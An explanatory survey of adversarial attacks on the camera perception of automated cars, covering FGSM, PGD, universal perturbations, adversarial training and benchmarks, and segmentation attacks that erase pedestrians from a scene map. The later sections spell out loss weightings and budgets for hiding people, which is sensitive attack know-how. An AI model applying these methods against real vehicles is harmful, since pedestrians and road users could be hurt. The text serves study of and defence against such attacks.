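# Adversarial attacks that make a car's camera system miss real objects or see false ones

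## Camera perception in a car and the two kinds of error

An adversarial attack on a car's camera system is a deliberate change to the image, the scene in front of the car or the light reaching the lens, intended to make the software that interprets the images give a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The two errors that matter most in traffic are false negatives, where the software fails to report a pedestrian, vehicle or sign that is there, and false positives, where it reports one that is not there. An attack that causes a false negative is called a hiding attack, and one that causes a false positive is called an appearing attack.

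Cameras are cheap and record lettering, colours and lane paint that radar cannot, so many automated cars depend on them. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the cameras, radar and laser scanners of automated vehicles. In 41 of them, the attacker altered the raw input to a sensor and left the car's software alone. Most of the studies used recorded data or simulators, and only some tested the attack physically. Several stages of processing lie between a wrong output and a wrong manoeuvre, so an attack that produces a wrong output in these tests may not change how a car drives.

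### From the lens to the brakes

The Cityscapes collection of street images, which much of the research on road scenes uses, illustrates the first stage well. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a stereo camera behind the windscreen of a moving car, with two-megapixel sensors that took 17 frames a second. The sensors had rolling shutters, which expose a frame row by row. Software then filled in the full colour of each pixel from the sensor's mosaic of colour filters, corrected the geometry, and compressed 16 bits of brightness per pixel to the usual 8, which gives a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who edits the stored image changes these final values directly, while a pattern stuck on a road sign has to remain effective after the camera has captured it and the software has processed it. At 50 km/h, the car also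 moves about 80 centimetres between frames.

The image then goes to a neural network, and the types of network differ in what they output. A classifier gives one set of class probabilities for a whole image, such as a sign cropped out of the frame, and the most probable class is the answer. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation network gives class probabilities for every pixel, so each pixel gets a label such as road, car or person. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, ran one such network, ICNet, on frames of 1024 by 2048 pixels. With the 19 classes scored in Cityscapes, that is about forty million probabilities per frame, and ICNet processed 19 to 26 frames a second on a graphics card. A depth network estimates a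 distance for every pixel instead of a class.

A car may run several perception models on the same camera image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a setup that runs detection, segmentation and tracking models this way, then converts the detector's two-dimensional boxes into three-dimensional ones.

Tracking links each object's boxes across successive frames. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, tracking-by-detection, step by step. The software stores the centre, size and proportions of each object's box, and how fast the centre and size are changing. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, predicts where each box should be in the next frame. A matching algorithm pairs the new detections with the predicted boxes so that the total mismatch is as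 small as possible, and the software uses each paired detection to correct that object's stored values.

One wrong box therefore need not become a wrong track, since the matching step can reject a detection that fits no prediction. A sustained attack is another matter. Wu and colleagues attacked only the detectors, in a driving simulator, and scored the trackers behind them with a measure called MOTA:

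MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / (number of real objects)

A perfect tracker scores 100%. In the worst reported case, the score fell to −772.6%, which means nearly nine errors for every real object, most of them false detections.

Planning software uses the tracks to forecast where each road user will go, then picks a path and a speed. Control software turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. Each module relies on the one before it being correct, as Khan and colleagues point out, so a perception error can affect how the car drives.

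### What counts as a miss or a phantom

The meaning of the two errors depends on the unit being counted. For segments, the table below follows *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019). For the whole system, it follows *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which uses the terms "safety-critic miss" and "safety-critic ghost".

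| Level | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The pixel shows a person, but its label is another class | The label is person, but the pixel shows something else |
| Segment (a connected patch of one class) | A real patch has no overlap with its class in the prediction | A predicted patch has no overlap with its class in the true labelling |
| Object | No box of the right class, above the confidence threshold, overlaps the object enough | A box above the threshold matches no real object |
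| Whole system | The software treats a dangerous situation as safe | The software treats a safe situation as dangerous |

Under the strict segment rule, erasing 1,199 of a pedestrian's 1,200 pixels does not count as a miss, because the remaining pixel still overlaps. Rottmann and colleagues also treat each connected patch as one instance, so two people walking shoulder to shoulder form a single segment, and an attack can erase one of them without adding to the count of misses. For boxes, the overlap required is a convention, often at least half by the measure explained below. If a box that matched an object exactly is shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap drops to a third, and the box counts as both a miss and a phantom.

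Errors at the system level are rarer because many mistakes don't affect steering or braking. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which the car would not have reacted to anyway. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, nobody on board will notice if the sensing software loses track of a slower car 100 metres ahead for only a tenth of a second.

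A system can also fail dangerously when it has detected every object. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and another car is stationary 150 metres ahead. If the stationary car is in the lane and there is no time to change lanes, the moving car must immediately start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If the stationary car is on the verge, the moving car does not need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, an error of about 3% of the distance. An attack on estimated depth or position could therefore cause a system-level miss without hiding any object.

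### Scoring a segmentation

The usual score for a segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class it takes the pixels where prediction and truth agree and divides them by all the pixels that carry the class in either:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pixels labeled with the class in both the prediction and the ground truth, FP (false positives) is the number labeled with it only in the prediction, and FN (false negatives) is the number labeled with it only in the ground truth. mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

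In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, a single pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high covers 1,200 of 524,288 pixels, or 0.23%. If the network labels every pixel correctly and an attack then turns the pedestrian into road, pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, falls from 100% to 99.77%. The person IoU falls from 1 to 0 / (0 + 0 + 1,200), which is zero. If all 19 classes occur in the image and the road covers 200,000 pixels, the mIoU falls from 1 to about 0.95.

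If the attack instead leaves the real pedestrian unchanged and adds a phantom of the same size next to it, pixel accuracy is again 99.77%, but the person IoU is 1,200 / (1,200 + 1,200 + 0) = 0.5. A network that found only half of the real pedestrian's pixels and produced no false ones would also score 0.5. IoU combines both kinds of error, so a drop in it does not show whether an attack hid people, added false ones or only made their outlines less accurate.

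Missing one pedestrian barely changes a score calculated over a whole test set. Cordts and colleagues calculate IoU by adding up the pixel counts over all test images before dividing. Their finely labelled images contain seven people on average, so 500 such images would contain about 3,500. If all of them were equally large, missing one would lower an otherwise perfect person IoU from 1 to 0.9997. Human labels are less exact than that. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, and on 98% when unclear regions were excluded. The remaining 2% is almost nine times the area of the pedestrian in the example.

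Large objects also affect IoU more than small ones do. If a nearby person of 100 by 300 pixels is in the same image as the 20-by-60 person, erasing the smaller one still leaves a person IoU of 0.96. To correct for this, Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score, iIoU, which weights each real object's pixels by the average object size in its class divided by that object's own size. In this example iIoU is 0.5, which better reflects that one of the two people is missing.

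### Trading one error for the other

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If a pedestrian at dusk scores 0.45 and a shadow scores 0.40, a threshold of 0.5 discards the pedestrian, and a threshold of 0.3 keeps the shadow as well. Only a threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 gets both right. Lowering the threshold makes a hiding attack harder, since the attacker must push the score further down, and makes an appearing attack easier by the same amount.

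The choice of decision rule in segmentation also trades missed objects against false ones. The standard rule gives each pixel its most probable class. Rottmann and colleagues compared this with a rule that first divides each probability by the class's frequency at that position in the training images. Suppose a network gives a pixel 90% for road and 10% for person. The standard rule picks road. But if road fills that position in 60% of training images and a person in 1%, the quotients are 1.5 for road and 10 for person, so the second rule picks person. On Cityscapes, the second rule missed markedly fewer human segments, but more of what it labelled human was wrong.

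A car that misses an object does not brake for it. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, which carried laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classed her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but it never predicted her path correctly or slowed down for her. Concern about false alarms also played a part. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a function that delayed any planned braking by one second, which Uber's engineers had added to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

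A phantom instead makes the car brake for nothing, which puts it at risk of being hit from behind. Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026) reports a car that stopped dead on the approach to a European motorway tunnel, apparently for no reason. The car behind avoided a collision by emergency braking. The Hungarian outlet says such systems can mistake shadows and tunnel edges for obstacles.

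The harm from braking for a phantom object seems to depend on how hard the car brakes and who is following. Tesla drivers complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, though none reported a complete stop (*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, 2026). The US road-safety regulator closed its inquiry into 695,000 of the cars in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

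### What the attacker knows and can reach

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, so they can calculate which small change to each pixel would worsen the output most. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can try inputs and watch the outputs, or compute the attack on their own model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car's model. Khan and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the structure but not the parameters. White-box tests are good for finding out how fragile a model is, but a stranger attacking a commercial car is usually closer to the black-box case.

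An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. For a classifier, the target is a single class, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. For a segmentation network, it can be a complete map, such as the correct map with every person replaced by road. Bär and colleagues also distinguish perturbations computed for one image from universal ones, which use the same pattern to fool the model on many images. This matters for a moving car because an attacker with a universal pattern does not have to compute a new one for every frame.

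An attacker who changes the digital image controls every pixel, but needs a way into the car's electronics or into data that the car receives. Bär and colleagues mention information shared between vehicles as one possible loophole. Changing the physical scene takes only a printer or some paint. The typical tool is the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern confined to a small area, which has to keep working as distance, angle and daylight change. An attacker can also alter the light reaching the camera instead of the objects, by shining a projector or laser or by putting something over the lens.

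Ordinary errors occur at some rate in the scenes a car happens to meet, but an attacker searches for conditions that force an error. This weakens a common argument for redundancy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes three separately built sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability at most *p* and raises a false alarm with probability at most *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6*cp*², where *c* allows for some dependence between their errors. With *c* = 1, systems that each make either error once in 100,000 hours would together err less than once in a billion hours. This calculation requires the errors to be close to independent, and an attacker who can disturb two of the systems at once could make them fail together.

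## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers developed most of these attack methods on image classifiers before applying them to road scenes. They mostly used a few standard image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including automobiles, trucks and frogs, and CIFAR-100 is a harder version with a hundred classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

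### The first adversarial examples

A change too small for a person to see does not turn a picture of a bus into a picture of something else, so one might expect a good classifier to keep its answer too. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this expectation fails. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* output *l*:

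minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network gives the label *l* a high probability, and *c* sets the weight given to the size of the change. The researchers repeated the search with different values of *c* to find a small change that still fooled the network.

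The attack worked on every image and every network tested. It made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack also made a network that only decided whether a picture showed a car miss cars it had previously recognised. This was already a hiding attack, although on single pictures rather than a road scene.

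Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters much more than its size.

### Many small changes that add up

A simple calculation shows why direction matters so much. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products to get a score. Suppose the image has 10,000 inputs, like a 100 by 100 pixel grey picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 2.5 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

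If the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and all 10,000 changes together raise it by 1.0. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Matching the signs to the weights is therefore a hundred times as effective as choosing them at random, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

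Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put this in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* inputs, weights of average size *m* and a largest change of ε per input, the score can grow by ε*mn*. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the limit per pixel stays the same. If the weights are equal in size, the effect is √*n* times that of random noise. For a colour frame of 1024 by 2048 pixels, which has about 6.3 million inputs, that factor would be roughly 2,500.

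Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough near a given image for the same trick to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation because it found more non-linearity in the attack direction than in random directions. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their argument works whether or not the explanation is correct.

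### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and θ the network's parameters. *J* is the loss used in training, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust parameters, then gives the gradient ∇ₓ*J*, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose a little. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, multiplies the signs by the budget ε and adds the results to the image. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 or 92, whatever the size of its gradient.

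This takes a single gradient computation, where the 2013 search needed many. A budget equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to change how GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 out of 255, a "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People could still read these digits easily.

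The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step method produces a wrong top label for 63 to 69% of ImageNet images at budgets from 2 to 32. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore adds at most six percentage points, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image and a large step goes well beyond that region.

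The same experiments also produced false positives from images that contained no object. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, and in 98.35% of cases it gave some digit a probability above one half. With a CIFAR-10 network, they took one gradient step from a noise image towards a chosen class. This produced a "truck" every time and an "airplane" in 24.7% of attempts, with an average of 75.3% over the ten classes. Making a car's detector see a false object is harder, because these classifiers had to divide 100% among their classes, and none of the classes meant "nothing here". When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the digit network separate outputs that could all stay low, its error rate on noise fell to 68%.

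### Carlini and Wagner, universal perturbations and PGD

By 2016, several defences seemed to stop the known attacks, including defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed attacks that broke defensive distillation and concluded that it had only limited value.

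The distilled networks had very large gaps between their class scores. When the last layer turned such scores into probabilities, the results were so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanished, and the older attacks had nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner worked with the raw scores *Z* instead. For a target class *t* they minimised

‖δ‖ + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), −κ )

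The first term is the size of the change δ. The second compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and it falls until the target leads by a margin κ. With a larger κ, the network misclassifies the adversarial example more confidently. The attack has versions that measure size by the combined change over the whole image, the largest change to any one pixel, or the number of pixels changed.

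These attacks compute a new change for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that a change computed for one image can often work on others, because its direction matters more than the exact starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this into a method for universal perturbations. Their algorithm applies one shared pattern to each image in a sample. Whenever the pattern fails on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push that image to another label, adds it to the pattern and then shrinks the pattern back to the size limit. After enough passes, the pattern fools the network on most images, including images outside the sample.

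The attack that later work uses most is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard way to test a network:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

*L* is the loss, α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel back to within the budget of its original value. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, so a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. This may happen because the attack, unlike the single-step method, recomputes the gradient at every step, while all the other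 pixels move too.

PGD might still get stuck and miss a much stronger attack nearby. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs produced different altered images but reached almost the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They had no proof, and the evidence doesn't rule out a rare input with a much higher loss that gradients would not lead to.

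### Attacking a network the attacker cannot inspect

All these methods need the network's parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, can compute the attack on a substitute network, but it works only if it transfers to the target.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made for one network fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different design on the first half and one on the second, and tested each network on the adversarial examples computed for the others. Transfer was weak when the changes were only just large enough to fool the source network. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of the examples, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the network trained on the other half misclassified 43%,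 and the differently designed network trained on the same half misclassified 98%. Random noise of that size still caused errors on less than 3% of images.

A black-box attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the network's design or training images, but must change the image more. The success rate is also hard to predict. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped the roles of the two networks with the same design, the enlarged attack succeeded 27% of the time instead of 43%.

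Different networks also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, which helps an attacker who wants to cause a particular error. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on a much simpler linear-type classifier. When both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random among the nine wrong digits.

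Adding more camera networks of the same kind would protect a car very little against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random starting values and combined their answers. The error rate was 91.1% when the attack was computed against all twelve, and still 87.9% when it was computed against just one. Networks with different designs and training data should share fewer weaknesses, and a laser scanner does not receive the camera's pixels.

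### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean images and fast gradient sign examples equal weight during training. Their maxout network's error rate on the fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

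They tested this network with the same single-step attack that they had trained it on, which turned out to be too easy a test. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step examples at larger budgets, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Their own approach was to state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

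*S* is the set of changes within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most for a given image and parameters. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average of those worst losses low. If the worst loss is small for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network on it.

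For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the worst changes, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters as if the attacked images were ordinary ones. With seven PGD steps per image, this takes roughly eight times as many gradient computations as normal training. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

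The table gives accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy, also adversarially trained | 64.2% |
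| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Attacks made using an ordinary copy barely worked, while those made using an adversarially trained copy lowered accuracy by 23 points. A black-box test with a poorly chosen substitute can therefore make a network look safer than it is.

The size of the network also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks to resist PGD attacks, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training had worked on them. This could be a problem for cars, whose networks have to be small enough to process many frames a second on onboard hardware.

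### The cost on clean images

With ordinary training, the network in the table classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. Papers on defences seldom report this comparison. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made it for 186 adversarially trained models, matching each with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar design where one existed. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both at a budget of 8, and by 8.5 on ImageNet at a budget of 4.

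The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain. Most of the designs in that group had no published accuracy for an ordinary version, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related design instead. Only ten models had an exact match, and their average loss in accuracy was 14.0 points. The ImageNet comparison needed no substitutes.

This loss of accuracy would affect a car all the time, since nearly every frame it processes is unattacked. If adversarial training makes a network miss more pedestrians in those frames, it could do more harm than the attacks it prevents. Clean accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show how large that effect would be on a road, but any defence that lowers clean accuracy could have the same problem.

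### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to need much less computation but then failed, often because they made the gradient useless to attackers without making the network more robust.

A defence can appear to work perfectly because it blocks the usual way of finding adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 100 rounds to 96 and 105 rounds to 112, so an attacker who raises a pixel from 100 to 105 changes the network's input by 16.

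Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. If a defence includes a step like rounding, their attack runs that step normally in the forward direction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, for example by treating the pixel as unchanged. If a defence adds randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

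If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, this suggests that the white-box attack was not working properly, because an attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who knows less. In RobustBench's public ranking, for example, a defence based on differential equations kept 71.28% accuracy under the standard test, but only 64.20% once the testers added examples transferred from another model.

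### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When each team chose its own attacks, a high score could mean either a robust network or a weak test. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a common ranking in 2020 that tests every model with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. The set combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's output. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The attacks don't need to be tuned for each defence, which removes one way of getting an inflated score.

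No fixed test can account for every defence, so Croce and colleagues exclude defences that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also accept results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, and list the lowest known accuracy under attack for each model.

Of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 ranking, four have less than 1.5% accuracy under attack, although they classify between 89% and 94% of clean images correctly. Two of those four appeared at major peer-reviewed conferences. The network of Mądry and colleagues was much more accurate under attack. They measured 45.8% accuracy with PGD, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for a version of their model.

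In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8 and an accuracy of 93.68% on clean images. Its developers trained a very large network with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary network in the ranking scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The best robust accuracy in 2020 was 65.87%, so the record rose by about eight points in a little over five years. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

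Such figures are only upper limits, because a different attack can lower them. MeanSparse, another model in the list, adds an operation to a trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their average. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been the record, but an attack that replaced the new operation with a smooth approximation reduced it to 73.10%.

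Accuracy is lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the leading model in the RobustBench ranking has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at a budget of 8. On ImageNet, Bunzel lists the top entry at 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of 4, half the CIFAR budget. That entry is also a MeanSparse model, so an adapted attack might lower its score. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

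### Between a classifier and a car

Robust accuracy counts every wrong label equally. Mislabeling a truck as an automobile counts the same as mislabeling it as a frog, although a car would have to avoid a truck or an automobile and might ignore a frog. A classifier also assigns only one label to each picture, and the pictures mostly show one object. A road scene contains many objects, and an attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian may need to leave the road, the parked cars and the other people looking normal. Only experiments on segmentation networks can show whether this makes the attack harder, or whether two million pixel labels make it easier by giving the attacker more outputs to exploit.

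The attacker in these experiments can set every pixel value exactly. A printed pattern could hardly reproduce a change of one step out of 255, and someone at the roadside can't alter the sky or road surface behind a sign. But a sticker can change a few hundred pixels by 200 steps each, far more than the budget of 8 steps per pixel, so a robust accuracy of 73.71% under that budget doesn't show that a classifier resists stickers.

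The experiments also test each image separately. A camera that takes 17 frames a second, like the one used for Cityscapes, records about 50 frames of a sign during a three-second approach, with the sign growing larger in each. An attack that works on one frame may fail on the next, and the tracking software may discard a single odd result. Robust accuracy can't be used to calculate the chance of a sustained error, because consecutive frames look alike and an attack that fools the network once may well keep fooling it for a second or more.

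## Experiments that erase or invent objects in a segmentation

To make a segmentation network overlook a pedestrian, an attacker has to change hundreds or thousands of pixel labels together. The network computes each label from a wide area around the pixel, and neighbouring pixels' areas overlap almost entirely, so a change that turns one pixel from person to road may turn its neighbour back to person. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, expected this to give an attacker less freedom than in image classification. Their experiments and others on stored street images showed that an attacker still has plenty of freedom.

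### Building the target map

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used the network's own output to make a map of the labels their attack should produce. The attacker runs the unaltered image through the network, then gives every pixel labelled "person" in the output the label of the nearest pixel labelled something else. All other pixels keep their labels.

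Suppose a pedestrian stands on a pavement in front of a building. In the target map, the pixels around the feet become pavement and those around the head become building, so the map shows the same street without the pedestrian. If the pedestrian stands next to a parked car, some of the pixels become car instead, which extends the car into the pedestrian's place. A driving system might still avoid that spot because it is wrongly labelled as car.

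The attacker copies the network's output because nobody has correct labels for a new image. Researchers therefore also score the attack against the network's output. A pixel counts as hidden if the network labelled it person in the clean image and gives it any other label in the attacked one, whether or not a person was there. The new label can be rider, the Cityscapes class for people on bicycles and motorcycles, whom a car also has to avoid.

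Metzen and colleagues call this a dynamic target, because it follows the scene as the camera moves. They also tested a static target, a single fixed map imposed on every image. A burglar could use one against a surveillance camera by saving the network's output for the empty scene and imposing it during the break-in. On a moving car, a fixed map would soon stop matching the road.

### Moving the image towards the target

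Both teams used the same iterative update to find the change ξ that they added to the image *x*:

ξ⁰ = 0

ξⁿ⁺¹ = Clip( ξⁿ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x + ξⁿ), y_target)) )

Here *f* is the network, *y*_target is the target map, and *J* is the loss averaged over all pixels. The procedure is nearly the same as PGD and clips to the budget in the same way, but it has a minus sign because the attacker lowers the loss for a chosen wrong answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Fischer and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step and took about 12 steps at a budget of 10.

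With a plain average, the attack has little reason to hide anyone. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels with a single pedestrian of 1,200 pixels, there are 436 other pixels for every person pixel, and all of them already have their target label. Metzen and colleagues therefore added a weight ω between 0 and 1:

J_ω = (1/N) · [ ω · (sum of losses over person pixels) + (1 − ω) · (sum of losses over all other pixels) ]

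*N* is the number of pixels. At ω = 0.5 all pixels count equally, and at ω = 1 the attack ignores the background. The researchers chose ω = 0.9999, so each person pixel counted 9,999 times as much as a background pixel. The pedestrian in the example would then have about 23 times the weight of the whole background.

Pixels that already have the target label can also weaken the attack. The loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about them, so the attack may use much of its allowed perturbation to raise the confidence of a road pixel from 80% to 95% while another pixel is still labeled as a person. Metzen and colleagues avoided this by setting the loss to zero for any pixel that the network gave its target label with more than 75% confidence. An attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem because it has only one output to change.

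### Hiding people in one image at a time

Fischer and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, an early segmentation network that reduces the image to a coarse feature map and then enlarges that map to full size. They tried to hide every person in half-resolution Cityscapes validation images. With a perturbation limit of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background.

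These averages don't show how many pedestrians disappeared. If the attack leaves 15% of a 1,200-pixel pedestrian, the remaining 180 pixels could be a recognisable head and shoulders or scattered specks that later software would discard. Three per cent of the background is about 15,700 pixels, thirteen times the area of that pedestrian, so the attack may also cause errors elsewhere that are larger than the object it hides.

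In a variant, Fischer and colleagues computed the change for the whole image but applied it only to the people. It still hid most of the person pixels in the example they show. Over the whole validation set, the restriction reduced the share of hidden pixels when only small changes to pixel values were allowed, but the share recovered when larger changes were allowed. The noise on the people themselves evidently causes much of the effect. A pattern optimised for those pixels alone might have hidden more of them, because this one was computed on the assumption that the surroundings would change too.

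### One pattern for all images

Earlier work on classifiers had found universal perturbations, but without control over the resulting label. Metzen and colleagues looked for universal perturbations using the same update for 60 steps, but averaged the gradient over all training images before each step. They then added the resulting pattern to 500 validation images not used in the search. Their version of FCN-8s had an IoU of 64.8% on clean images.

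The static target was the labelled map of one street scene in Mönchengladbach, and the pattern for it was computed from 2,975 training images. The pattern for the dynamic target was computed from the 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians. The table shows the results on the validation images.

| Budget | Imposed scene: pixels that match it | Hiding: pedestrian pixels hidden | Hiding: background preserved |
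|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

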